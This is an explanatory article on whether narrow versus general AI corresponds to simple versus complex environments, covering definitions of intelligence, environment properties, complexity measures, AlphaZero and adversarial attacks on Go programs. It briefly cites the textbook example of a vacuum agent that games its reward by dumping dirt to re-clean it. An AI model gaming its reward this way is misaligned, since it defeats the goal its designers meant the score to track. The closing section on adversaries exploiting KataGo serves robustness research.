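# Narrow AI on controlled, simple systems and general AI on complex systems: whether the distinction marks a real boundary

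## Two distinctions that are often treated as one

People discussing artificial intelligence (AI) often rely on the rule of thumb that narrow AI works because its surroundings are simple and controlled, and that only a general AI could cope with the open, complex world outside them. This rule combines two distinctions. The first is how many kinds of task the machine can handle. A chess engine only plays chess, while a chatbot can draft a contract and suggest a recipe. The second is how complex the target system is, meaning the part of the world, real or simulated, that the machine predicts or acts on. These distinctions are independent by definition, since the atmosphere is complex whatever program is used to predict it, and a chess program is narrow wherever it is installed.

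Whether the two distinctions coincide in practice affects the case for building general AI. If complex problems require general AI, anyone who wants machine help with epidemics or supply chains has a reason to build it, despite whatever risks it brings. That reason is weaker if specialised programs can do much of the work.

### Narrow and general

Narrow AI is built for one task or kind of task, and its makers must rebuild or retrain it before it can do another. General AI handles many kinds of task, including some for which its makers did not prepare it. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an edited volume that helped to spread the term, gave playing chess, diagnosing diseases and driving cars as examples of narrow tasks. They loosely described general systems as ones that can handle many different complex problems in many different settings, and can learn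 to deal with problems that nobody knew about when the system was made. This description already combines the range of problems a system can solve with the complexity of those problems. Their narrow tasks also include one with uncontrolled surroundings, since cars drive on public streets, where a fallen tree or a child chasing a ball can appear without notice.

*Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) offers a practical test of whether a system is narrow: does a human have to reprogram or reconfigure it when the context or task changes a little? Narrowness by this test is a matter of degree. Goertzel holds that no real system, humans included, is general without limit, because every real system has limited time and memory and will be unacceptably slow at learning some things. Researchers disagree about whether narrow and general systems lie on a continuum. Goertzel's "core AGI hypothesis"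 is that building systems of broad scope is qualitatively different from building narrower ones. Many researchers who came to the subject through the recent successes of neural networks expect gradual improvement to turn narrow systems into general ones.

Goertzel judged the language models of mid-2023, the programs behind chatbots, to be narrow, although their scope was broad compared with any individual human mind. He proposed the term "closed-scope" for them, the scope being some subset of the tasks exemplified on the internet. His criterion is whether a system can go beyond what its training material covered, rather than how many tasks it can do. Whether it can go further depends on what the system encounters as well as on how it is built, so the proposal partly merges the two distinctions again. By the simpler criterion of range of tasks, a chatbot is far more general than a chess engine.

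### Controlled, simple, complicated and complex

In a controlled system, people have fixed the possible states, permitted actions and measure of success in advance. In an open system, objects, rules, actors or goals can appear that nobody listed. A simple system's behaviour follows from a few known rules, even if the number of possible states is enormous. A complex system has many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to predict from the parts.

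"Controlled" and "simple" mean different things, though people use them interchangeably, perhaps because chess is both. A comet's path round the sun is simple because it follows from a few laws, but it is not controlled, since no person set its course or decided what would count as success. A simulated stock exchange with thousands of traders, each programmed with different habits, is controlled because the programmers have fixed every permitted trade and the scoring method. It is still complex, since nobody can predict the next crash from the list of traders. A very simple system can also be open, as with a coin-sorting machine, because the mint may issue a new coin that the machine was not built to sort.

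"Complex" also differs from "complicated". A mechanical watch has many parts, but a watchmaker can predict the effect of removing one wheel, because each part does its own job and the whole is the sum of those jobs. City traffic is not a sum of this kind, because closing one street changes the routes of drivers who never used it. *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (Goertzel, 2002) offers a way to make this difference more exact. It defines a pattern in a thing as a process that at least approximately produces the thing and is simpler than it. The emergence of two things is the amount of pattern present when they are together, beyond the pattern in each of them alone. A complicated system would have many parts and little emergence, and a complex one would have a lot of emergence. Goertzel concedes that no reasonably simple mathematical definition could capture everything people mean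 by the word.

Some systems are borderline, and whether they count as simple or complex depends on how complexity is measured. A simulated flock of birds may run on three short rules for each bird, which makes it simple if the measure is the length of the rules. But the flock's shape a minute later is hard to work out without running the simulation, which makes it complex if the measure is the difficulty of prediction.

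### How the machines learn and how people test them

Most current AI systems are neural networks, and *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) explains how they learn. A network computes an output f(x) from an input x. The structure of the function is fixed, but it has many adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that reduces some measure of error. In supervised learning, the error is the gap between the network's output and a target output in a set of examples, such as the correct label for a picture. Reinforcement learning has no target outputs. The system acts, passes from one state to another, and the error depends on how well its estimate of a state's value fits with the states that follow. Programs learned chess and Go this way by playing against themselves, starting from little more than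 the rules.

A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it, and a chatbot is a language model further trained to answer people. In AI products, an agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and observes the results. Textbooks use the word more widely. *What is Artificial Intelligence?* counts anything that acts in an environment as an agent, including thermostats and countries.

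Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Because people choose the tasks and scoring beforehand, a benchmark is itself a controlled system, even when its questions are about an uncontrolled one. This makes claims about open systems awkward to test. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a model was trained and those in which it is used. For example, a network that learned to read X-rays from one hospital's scanner may do worse on another's. Novelty is a stronger change, in which the target system gains objects, actors, rules or goals that the AI system was not prepared for.

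### Four combinations

With the two distinctions apart, there are four ways to combine them. Taking simple and complex as the second distinction gives the following examples.

| | Simple target system | Complex target system |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow AI** | A chess engine | A learned weather model |
| **General AI** | A chatbot playing chess | An agent running a small business |

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could only play chess. A learned weather model is about as narrow. It is a network trained on past records of the atmosphere, and it uses present temperatures, winds and pressures to predict their values some hours ahead. It cannot hold a conversation or play a game. But the atmosphere is a standard example of a complex system, in which a small disturbance in one place can alter the weather far away.

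The chatbot that plays chess is the reverse case. The same program can translate a letter or explain a tax form, but playing chess doesn't require that breadth. An agent that runs a small business does need it, because it has to set prices, order stock and answer complaints while suppliers miss deliveries and customers try to talk it into discounts.

The weather model is a narrow AI applied to a complex system, and the chess-playing chatbot is a general AI applied to a simple one. Neither could exist if the two distinctions were the same. This is the first reason to doubt the rule of thumb, but it is a limited one, because the table doesn't show how well each of the four AIs works.

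A defender of the rule could reasonably reply that the weather is complex but not very open. Tomorrow's atmosphere will still have temperatures and pressures, no competitor will enter it with a new strategy, and the model only has to predict it, not act on it. Perhaps people who state the rule mean that only general AI can cope with *open* systems, rather than complex ones. The weather model is not a counterexample to that claim, but the claim is different from the usual one and more specific.

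### Block worlds and expert systems

The pairing goes back to programs that were meant to be general. By 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had a program that solved simple puzzles and proved theorems in elementary logic. Simon predicted that in the foreseeable future such machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Dreyfus and Dreyfus write in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that critics saw no reason to think the methods would extend from easy problems to the complexity of the real world.

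Around 1970 much of the work moved into miniature worlds. The best known was the blocks world, a table with blocks of various shapes, where a program could move one block at a time, and only if nothing lay on top of it. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1968 and 1970, took typed commands in English about a simulated blocks world, moved the blocks and answered questions about them. Researchers chose the blocks world as a step towards ordinary life, though it now looks highly artificial. Minsky and Papert (1972), in their *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, named the blocks world and children's stories as their two main experimental worlds, and thought both better suited than puzzles and games to the study of common sense. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of the field, later recalled in *Lecture by Professor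 Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (1998) that researchers were optimistic that they could reproduce human intelligence by building larger and larger worlds.

A program in a miniature world can safely use the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement absent from its records as false. If the records list nothing on top of the red block, then nothing is on top of it and the program may pick it up. Airline timetables work the same way, since a flight that isn't listed doesn't exist. But the absence of an allergy from a patient's file may only mean that nobody asked. The assumption holds where somebody has listed everything, and that would still be true of a larger world of blocks.

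Geffner describes how hand-written programs tended to fail on cases that the programmer had not anticipated. The natural explanation was that the programs lacked knowledge, but it was not clear how to fix this. Some researchers set out to write down all of common sense, in the CYC project. Some presented their programs as demonstrations of abilities that the programs did not have. Others built expert systems, narrowing the domain until they could make all the relevant knowledge explicit. The rule of thumb plausibly comes from this last approach. Engineers had learned that they could get a program to work by narrowing both its task and its surroundings, and because they narrowed both together, the two kinds of narrowing came to look like one.

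But the failures had more than one cause. One was openness, since programs met cases that nobody had anticipated. Another was size. The mathematician James Lighthill, who reviewed the field in 1972, blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the growth in the number of ways a program can group the items it knows about. Twenty facts form about a million groups, and forty form about a trillion, so even a system with a few simple rules can have this problem. Neither openness nor size is complexity in the sense of interacting parts with unpredictable joint behaviour, so the record of the 1970s is poor evidence that complexity defeated the early programs.

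Geffner dates the impasse to the 1980s and says it led researchers to move from writing programs for ill-defined problems to developing algorithms for well-defined mathematical tasks. Some of these algorithms were the learning systems described above. Others were solvers, which need no training and compute an answer from a formal description of a problem. A planner, for instance, works on any problem for which someone can write down the starting situation, the available actions and the goal. It is general in the sense that it works across many domains, but a person has to supply a complete description each time. A system can therefore handle a broad range of tasks without being able to operate in open surroundings.

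Geffner has a further example that bears on the word "simple". The neural networks under discussion in 2018 took inputs of a fixed size. This was no obstacle in chess or Go, whose boards never grow, but it was one in the blocks world, where the next problem may contain more blocks than the last. Geffner calls the blocks world much the simpler of the two. The easier system was in this respect the harder one for the machine, because its makers had not fixed its size. (Geffner mentions attention mechanisms as a proposed remedy, and present-day language models, which rely on them, accept inputs of varying length.)

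### Landry's and Goertzel's versions

Forrest Landry, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, gives a clear recent statement of the pairing in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*. He describes narrow AI as a system that responds within a single domain, such as a medical question-answerer or a robot that operates only on one factory floor, and general AI as one that responds across many domains. He then says that planning in business or war needs a kind of general AI, because the world is complex and a strategist has to account for many things that happen at once and affect each other.

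Landry first distinguishes narrow from general AI by the number of domains, but then argues for general AI on the basis of the number of interactions. A single domain, such as the weather, can contain any number of interactions. He would therefore need a further premise, for example that the interactions in a war cross domains, so that a planner has to understand supply, morale and foreign politics together. This is quite plausible for war but less obviously true of every complex system, and it has to be shown case by case.

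Landry's remarks on GPT-4, which OpenAI released on the day of the conversation, also give a reason to separate the two distinctions. He was willing to call the model general in the sense that it took in material from several domains and responded across them, but he allowed that it might lack the causal reasoning that people use. So a system could be general by his criterion and still be unfit for the strategic work that he thought required generality. Whether narrow systems can handle complex problems matters more to Landry than to most people, because he sees real benefit in narrow AI and regards general AI as a danger to all life. The more of these problems narrow systems can handle, the less would be lost by doing without general AI.

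In a similar argument about government, Atreides says that the complexity of human systems is growing faster than people's ability to deal with it, and that scalable general AI is urgently needed to close the gap.

Ben Goertzel built the pairing into his definition of intelligence, "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment", which he takes from a 1993 book. Other things equal, he considers a system more intelligent if the goals it can achieve have greater total complexity, or if the set of environments in which it achieves them is more complex. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) prints his definition among some seventy others. Horst's also refers to a "complicated environment" and Nakashima's to a "complex" one, while Legg and Hutter's own refers to a "wide range of environments".

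A definition like this cannot serve as evidence for the rule of thumb. If intelligence partly means success in complex environments, it follows that a more intelligent system copes with more complexity, but not that it must be general. Goertzel's second clause refers to a *set* of environments, which can become more complex by including either more environments or harder ones. His informal version doesn't specify how to add up complexity across the set, so a system that mastered one extremely complex environment might score as high as one that managed a hundred easy ones.

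He does give a reason to expect complex environments to be hard for machines, which is the amount of computation required. He argues that with practically unlimited memory and computing power, a few hundred lines of code would be enough. The program would search all possible programs up to some enormous length for a simple one that would have achieved its goals in the past, and then run it. Practical methods have to search more cleverly. Genetic programming, which breeds and mutates candidate programs, worked well in his judgement when the goal was simple and the environment not too complex. On the hardware of 2002 it took days for moderately complex problems, and he thought millennia might be an optimistic estimate for steering a real system towards complex goals. This limit depends on the search method, so a better method would move it.

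## How the complexity of an environment is described and measured

Chess, the weather and a busy street are hard for machines for different reasons, and a single scale from simple to complex doesn't show those differences. One way to separate the reasons is to list the properties that a target system may or may not have. A mathematical definition of complexity gives a single number instead, but leaves out some of what the list includes.

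### A list of properties

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook, Russell and Norvig call the target system the agent's environment. A "task environment" also includes the measure of success and the agent's sensors and means of acting. The properties they list apply to the task environment as a whole, so the same part of the world can be rated differently for different tasks. For example, medical diagnosis is a series of separate problems if the task is to name a disease from a list of symptoms, but one long problem if the task includes ordering tests and following the patient through treatment.

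An environment is fully observable if the sensors detect everything relevant to the choice of action. A chess player sees the whole board, while a poker player cannot see the other hands. An environment is deterministic if its present state and the machine's action completely determine the next state. Russell and Norvig leave aside uncertainty about what other players will do, so chess counts as deterministic although nobody knows the opponent's next move. They add that most real situations contain so many hidden details that a designer has to treat the situation as random, even if the underlying laws are deterministic.

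Some environments contain other actors, meaning things whose behaviour is best described as pursuing a goal whose success depends on what the machine does. A chess opponent is an actor in this sense, unlike a blowing leaf. Other drivers are both partners in avoiding collisions and rivals for parking spaces. Acting at random can be rational against rivals, because they can exploit a predictable player.

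A static environment stays the same while the machine deliberates, but a dynamic one keeps changing, so a machine that has not yet decided has in effect decided to do nothing. In a sequential environment, present choices affect later ones. This is not the case for a robot that rejects faulty parts, which can judge each part separately. Environments may also be discrete, like chess, which has a finite number of positions, or continuous, like driving, where the car's speed and location vary smoothly.

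The last property on the list is whether the rules are known. Strictly speaking, this describes what the agent or its designer knows, not the environment. Someone playing solitaire knows the rules but can't see the face-down cards, and someone starting a new video game may see everything on the screen without knowing what the buttons do. An environment can therefore become easier in this respect without changing, once the agent has learned how it works.

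These ratings don't depend on whether an environment is physical or artificial. Russell and Norvig describe a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt, where the lighting never varies, only familiar kinds of part arrive, and the robot can only accept or reject them. A program that selects news for a website and sells advertising space handles no physical objects, but it has to learn what each reader and advertiser wants and change its plans when a news source goes offline.

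Comparing the weather or a business with a game requires two further properties. One is sensitivity to small errors. Suppose an error in measuring some system doubles every day. After twenty days, an error of one millionth grows to about one, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Measuring ten times more accurately extends the prediction by only a little over three days, because three doublings multiply an error by eight. Long-range prediction fails in such a system even if the system is deterministic and its rules are known. The weather is sensitive in this way. Moving one pawn by one square can also change the result of a chess game, but a program can record the position exactly, so there is no small error to grow.

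The other property is whether the measure of success is clear. Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner that earns points for the dirt it picks up. It can maximise its score by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again, so rewarding a clean floor works better. The measure is less clear for a taxi, which has to be fast, safe, legal, comfortable and profitable, because some of these goals conflict. According to online notes, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, on a later edition of the book, designers may not know how to write the measure down correctly or whose preferences matter. *Task Environments*, from Alex's Notes, gives the example of a personal assistant that has to learn what its owner likes.

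The following table rates five target systems. The ratings of chess, poker and driving on the first seven properties mostly follow the textbook. The ratings in the last two rows, and in the columns for the weather and a small business, are based on the definitions above and are more open to dispute.

| Property | Chess with a clock | Poker | Forecasting the weather | Driving on a city street | Running a small business |
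|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Observable** | Fully | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| **Deterministic** | Yes | No | Not in practice | No | No |
| **Other actors** | One rival | Several rivals | None | Many, partly cooperative | Many, partly cooperative |
| **Changes during deliberation** | Only the clock | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Choices affect later ones** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
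| **Discrete or continuous** | Discrete | Discrete | Continuous | Continuous | Both |
| **Rules known** | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |
| **Small errors grow** | No | No | Yes, within days | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| **Measure of success** | Clear | Clear | Clear | Several, in conflict | Several, in conflict |

The five systems cannot be ranked on this basis. Forecasting the weather is harder than poker because the weather is continuous and sensitive to error, but easier because nobody bluffs and the forecast doesn't alter the weather. Driving and running a small business both have the harder rating, or close to it, in almost every row. People call both the weather and a business "complex", even though forecasting the weather involves no rivals and has a clear measure of success, while running a business involves many rivals and its measure of success is disputed.

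The ratings also give little information about degree. Russell and Norvig rate a robot that sorts parts into bins the same as a taxi for observability, randomness, change and continuity. The two differ only in that the robot has no other actors to deal with and can treat each part separately, which hardly accounts for how much harder driving is. Russell and Norvig also rate medical diagnosis and refinery control identically. Their list leaves out the number of possibilities and how strongly the parts of a system interact. Other authors choose different properties. The philosophers Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, for example, list seven.

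### Small worlds, risk and uncertainty

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theory of rational choice that depends on a complete list of possibilities. He called a situation with such a list a small world. It consists of a set of future states, exactly one of which will occur, and a set of consequences. An action links each state to a consequence. Someone who can give every state a probability and every consequence a value can choose the action with the highest expected value. In a raffle with a hundred tickets at £1 each and one prize of £50, the states are the hundred possible winning tickets. A ticket returns 50p on average, so buying one has an expected loss of 50p.

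Savage gave a picnic and a game of chess as examples of situations that people cannot plan in this way. He didn't state the general principles behind them, but the two are hard to plan for different reasons. The rules of chess determine every legal sequence of moves, but there are about 10¹²⁰ of them, more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe, so no person or machine can examine them all. With a picnic, nobody can even list everything that might happen. For example, a planner may allow for rain and a late train but not for a wasps' nest under the table.

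The economist Frank Knight had drawn a related contrast in 1921 between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not. People can know probabilities from the design of a device, such as a die, or from long-run frequencies. Knight did not explicitly discuss incomplete lists of possibilities, but nobody can assign a probability to an event they have not thought of, so the picnic is a case of uncertainty. Chess involves no chance, so its difficulty is neither risk nor uncertainty in Knight's sense.

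The two difficulties call for different remedies. More computing power or a better search method helps in chess, because all the possibilities are there to be searched, but faster computers don't help the picnic planner find what is missing from the list. When the possibilities are known but too numerous to check, an approximate method is often enough. A politician who wants the shortest tour of fifty cities has about 3 × 10⁶² routes to compare, but can get a useful one by always going to the nearest city not yet visited.

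This suggests a more careful version of the rule that complex systems need general AI, in which narrow systems can cope with many possibilities but uncertainty requires generality. But complexity and uncertainty don't always go together. The atmosphere is complex, but forecasters can compare thousands of past forecasts with what happened, so tomorrow's chance of rain is closer to risk than to uncertainty. A new shop on a quiet street has fewer interacting parts, but its prospects are more uncertain because there is much less of a record to go on.

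Uncertainty does not always require an elaborate method either. Some managers predict which customers will buy again by ruling out anyone who has bought nothing for nine months. Wübben and von Wangenheim found in 2008 that this rule predicted more accurately than a standard statistical model that used more information. A very narrow procedure was enough here, but the question was also narrow and didn't include, for example, what the shop should sell.

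Savage's word "small" refers to the limited detail in the description of the states. A more detailed description is always possible and may lead to a different decision. Any formal model of an open system is a small world in this sense. The model can be useful for years and then fail when something happens that its makers left out.

### One number for all environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. To measure an environment's complexity, the formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long random string almost always has high complexity because there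 are far fewer short programs than long strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than n bits, so such programs can produce fewer than one in a thousand of the strings.

For Legg and Hutter, an environment takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent gets a reward for correctly guessing the number of heads. Guessing one is best with fair coins, but an intelligent agent would change its guess after noticing that the coins were heavily biased. The rewards define the goal, so changing the goal creates a different environment. Legg and Hutter consider every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and they require that the total reward in any of them never exceeds 1.

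The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where μ stands for an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in it, and the sum runs over all the environments. Every additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a complexity of 5 bits has a weight of 1/32, and one of 20 bits has a weight of 1/1,048,576, or about one in a million. Half the maximum reward in the first adds 1/64 to an agent's score. This is about 16,000 times as much as a perfect performance in the second would add. These are toy figures, since an ordinary board game would need a much longer program than 20 bits.

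The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that does not know which environment it is in should likewise expect a simple one. The weights reflect how probable each environment is before the agent has seen anything, not the environment's practical importance.

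Mastering any single complex environment therefore adds very little to a system's score. Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue, which gets a high reward in chess. Its score is still very low, because chess has a small weight and the machine can do nothing else. They rank it below a simple learning program that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed, and usually repeats whatever has worked best. By the same reasoning, a perfect weather model would score close to zero.

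Complex environments together still affect the score, because the total weight of those above a given complexity never reaches zero. It does shrink towards zero as that level rises, since the weights of all environments add up to no more than 1. According to Legg and Hutter, an agent with a very high score would have to do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. But most of the score comes from a wide range of fairly simple problems, which is nearly the reverse of the usual pairing of general AI with complex systems.

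Other definitions would rank the same machines differently, so whether general intelligence is mainly about complex environments depends partly on the definition. A superb weather model could largely satisfy Horst's definition, which refers to a "complicated environment", or Marvin Minsky's, which refers to solving "hard problems". Goertzel's, which refers to complex goals and a complex environment, lies somewhere between these and Legg and Hutter's. Goertzel apparently doesn't consider the two incompatible, since he has claimed that a system he was developing could, given enough resources, perform arbitrarily well on the ranking from which Legg and Hutter's formula derives.

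Kolmogorov complexity also differs from difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine an extremely complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The agent may never be able to predict what it will see next, but the problem is trivially easy. They call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. They weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty.

Even this definition of difficulty leaves out computing time. A short program could in principle play perfect chess by examining every possible game, but it would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. Measured by program length, chess has a simple solution, even though the game lies outside Savage's small worlds. Randomness also counts differently under program length than in the textbook list. An environment that tosses coins has low complexity because a short program can state the probabilities,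 even though a particular long sequence of tosses usually has high complexity.

No program can compute K for every object, so any practical test could only approximate an agent's score. K also depends on the choice of programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits but can still change the ranking of agents. A language with a built-in command for chess would make chess a very simple environment and raise Deep Blue's score. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, but acknowledge that nobody has found an elegant way to remove it.

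Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that Legg and Hutter's definition and Goertzel's both assume that the environment and the agent's goals exist before the agent starts work. They argue that general intelligence begins earlier, with identifying the problems to be solved. They add that when two agents meet without knowing each other's goals, the goals may form during the encounter. Legg and Hutter could reply that seemingly any test can be expressed as rewards, but somebody must first decide what to reward, and in a small business that decision can be a large part of the work. The objection identifies a real gap, though Weinbaum and Veitas offer no measure of their own and say that their concept can never be spoken of clearly.

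### Complexity for a particular machine

Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, try to combine the properties of an environment with those of the machine that works in it. They wrote the paper for a programme on AI in novel situations run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and draw on the programme's eight-level list of novelties. They aim to predict how much trouble an AI system will have when it moves from one domain to another.

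Some researchers distinguish between intrinsic and extrinsic complexity. Intrinsic complexity exists whether or not any AI system is at work, and includes everything in the environment and the possible ways of completing a given task. Extrinsic complexity depends on the agent, including its goals, possible plans and skills. For example, a large rock in the road is a serious obstacle for a robot vacuum cleaner but an insignificant one for a bulldozer.

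A rich environment can contain an easy task. A real street has far more kinds of object and interaction than a chessboard, but a self-driving car that only has to move forward one yard has an easier job than a program facing a strong chess opponent. Adding something to an environment can even make a task easier. A boulder placed in a maze adds one more kind of object, but it may block a wrong path and leave fewer routes to search.

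Unlike Legg and Hutter, Doctor and colleagues use "difficulty" to mean the challenge posed by a specific novelty within a space of possibilities. They use "complexity" to describe the whole space. They leave open whether tasks in a more complex domain are always more difficult or only more difficult on average.

One way to measure complexity from the agent's side is to find the smallest agent that can do the task. Doctor and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright by moving left and right. They trained a neural network under one strength of gravity, tested it under another, and measured how many layers it needed to balance the pole for 100 seconds (half marks) or 200 seconds (full marks). Higher performance generally required more layers, more so when gravity increased than when it decreased. Changing a single number can thus make a task harder in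 one direction than in the other, even though the objects and actions stay the same. The result covers one type of network and one toy problem, so it illustrates the method without showing that it works generally.

Doctor and colleagues' main example is an autonomous underwater vehicle that Wilson, McMahon and Aha described in 2014. Its planning software came from a simulator in which every change in the sensor readings meant a real change in the vehicle's situation. The sea is noisier, and many different readings can correspond to effectively the same situation. By their account, the software kept finding discrepancies between its readings and its model of the world and kept making new plans, so the vehicle could not carry out any non-trivial task. A vehicle in this state can freeze, drift off course and lose contact with its operators.

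The engineers fixed this by grouping the readings into ranges, called bounding boxes, before they reached the planner. If the expected depth is 50 metres, readings of 49.8 and 50.3 can both count as matching it. The existing planning software could then operate successfully in the open ocean. The engineers did not have to give the vehicle a wider range of skills, which counts against the idea that leaving a controlled system always requires a more general machine. But sensor noise is a well-known problem, and the engineers could design for it once they had identified it. The example doesn't show that a similar fix would work if the vehicle met something nobody had anticipated, such as a new kind of fishing net.

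Doctor and colleagues expect that moving from a closed world to an open one will often mean moving from a simple system to a complicated or complex one, but they say this is not necessarily so. Their abstract lists a significant increase in complexity among the usual challenges of leaving a simulator. They attribute the vehicle's failure to such an increase, because the real sea produced a larger and more varied set of readings than the simulated one.

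## Games and puzzles with fixed rules and very many possibilities

The rules of chess fit on a page, both players can see every piece, and nobody disputes the result. Apart from the opponent, nearly all the difficulty of the game comes from its size. John Tromp, in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, describes how he arrived at the number in the title. He drew random arrangements of pieces from a larger set, and he and other programmers then looked for either a game that leads to each arrangement or a proof that none exists. In *On the number of chess positions*, a forum thread, he reports that 56,011 of a million arrangements were legal, which gives an estimate accurate to about 1%. (The figure of 10¹²⁰ given earlier counts sequences of moves, and many sequences lead to the same position.)

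A computer that listed a billion positions a second would need about 1.5 × 10²⁸ years to list every chess position. Go has far more positions. Each of the 361 points on its board is empty, black or white, which gives 3³⁶¹ (about 10¹⁷²) arrangements, including some that the rules forbid. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) also uses the figure of 10¹⁷². A program for either game has to choose moves in positions it has never encountered.

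### How AlphaZero learned

DeepMind's program AlphaZero is the standard historical example of a narrow system that mastered games of this size. The strongest chess programs before it judged positions by features that people had chosen and tuned, such as the value of each piece and the safety of the king. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave AlphaZero only the rules (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

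Its neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. The network's parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations in many passes. Each pass starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates this position, and the search includes the result in the average value of every move that led there. Silver and colleagues describe in words how a pass chooses its moves: it favours those with few visits so far, a high probability and a high average value. The usual formula for this, known as PUCT, selects the move with the largest value of

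Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of passes through the position, n is the number of those that took this move, and c sets how much the search explores.

Suppose c is 1 and 100 passes have gone through a position, 79 of them by move A and 19 by move B. A has an average value of 0.30 and a probability of 0.6, so it scores 0.30 + 0.6 × 10/80 = 0.375. B has an average value of 0.25 and a probability of 0.3, so it scores 0.25 + 0.3 × 10/20 = 0.40. The next pass takes B, even though A has done better so far. If B then does badly, its average falls and the search returns to A.

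During training, AlphaZero plays both sides and chooses its moves according to how often the search visited them. The rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term compares the result with the network's estimate v. If the estimate was 0.6, this term is 0.16 after a win and 2.56 after a loss. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match π, the share of visits that the search gave to each move. The search usually chooses better than the network alone because it has looked ahead, so the network learns to produce directly what previously took a search. A search that uses the improved network is then stronger again, and the cycle repeats.

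AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a match of 100 games, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also beat a champion program at shogi (Japanese chess) by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws, and an earlier DeepMind program at Go by 60 games to 40.

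*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, presents AlphaZero as the first proof that a program can be both general and strong. This is true of the training method, which used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate, narrow network for each game, so the chess network cannot play Go.

### What a controlled game supplies

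This way of learning depends on things that people had fixed in advance. The rules work as a perfect simulator because they determine which position follows each move. A search looking twenty moves ahead therefore considers only possible positions, though it may misjudge how good they are. Practice games also require nothing but computing. AlphaZero trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, nearly three billion in total, and its early mistakes did no harm. Finally, the rules give each game an unambiguous result, so no person had to judge it. Someone learning to run a shop has none of these advantages, since each mistake loses real money and it may never be clear which decision was responsible.

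Chess engines have improved further since 2017. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network too, and its Elo rating has passed 3700, according to the chess news site Chessdom. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win. Ratings from different lists are not strictly comparable, but no human player's rating is close to Stockfish's. PYMNTS's *Chess Learns to Live With Its Robot Overlords* (2026) concludes that people can no longer compete with the best engines in a match. In Go, the strongest open-source program as of 2024 was KataGo, which learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero.

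### Weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of it. The adversary's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary opponent doesn't have access to that network, so the method is more powerful than playing many games.

Their first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing when this could still affect the result, and trained another adversary. This one led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo without search.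 It still won 95.7% when KataGo ran 4,096 search iterations before each move, which is enough for KataGo to play much better than any human.

Amateurs can beat both adversaries, even though the adversaries beat KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. Finding the weakness took access to KataGo's network, but human experts have learned the ring strategy and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

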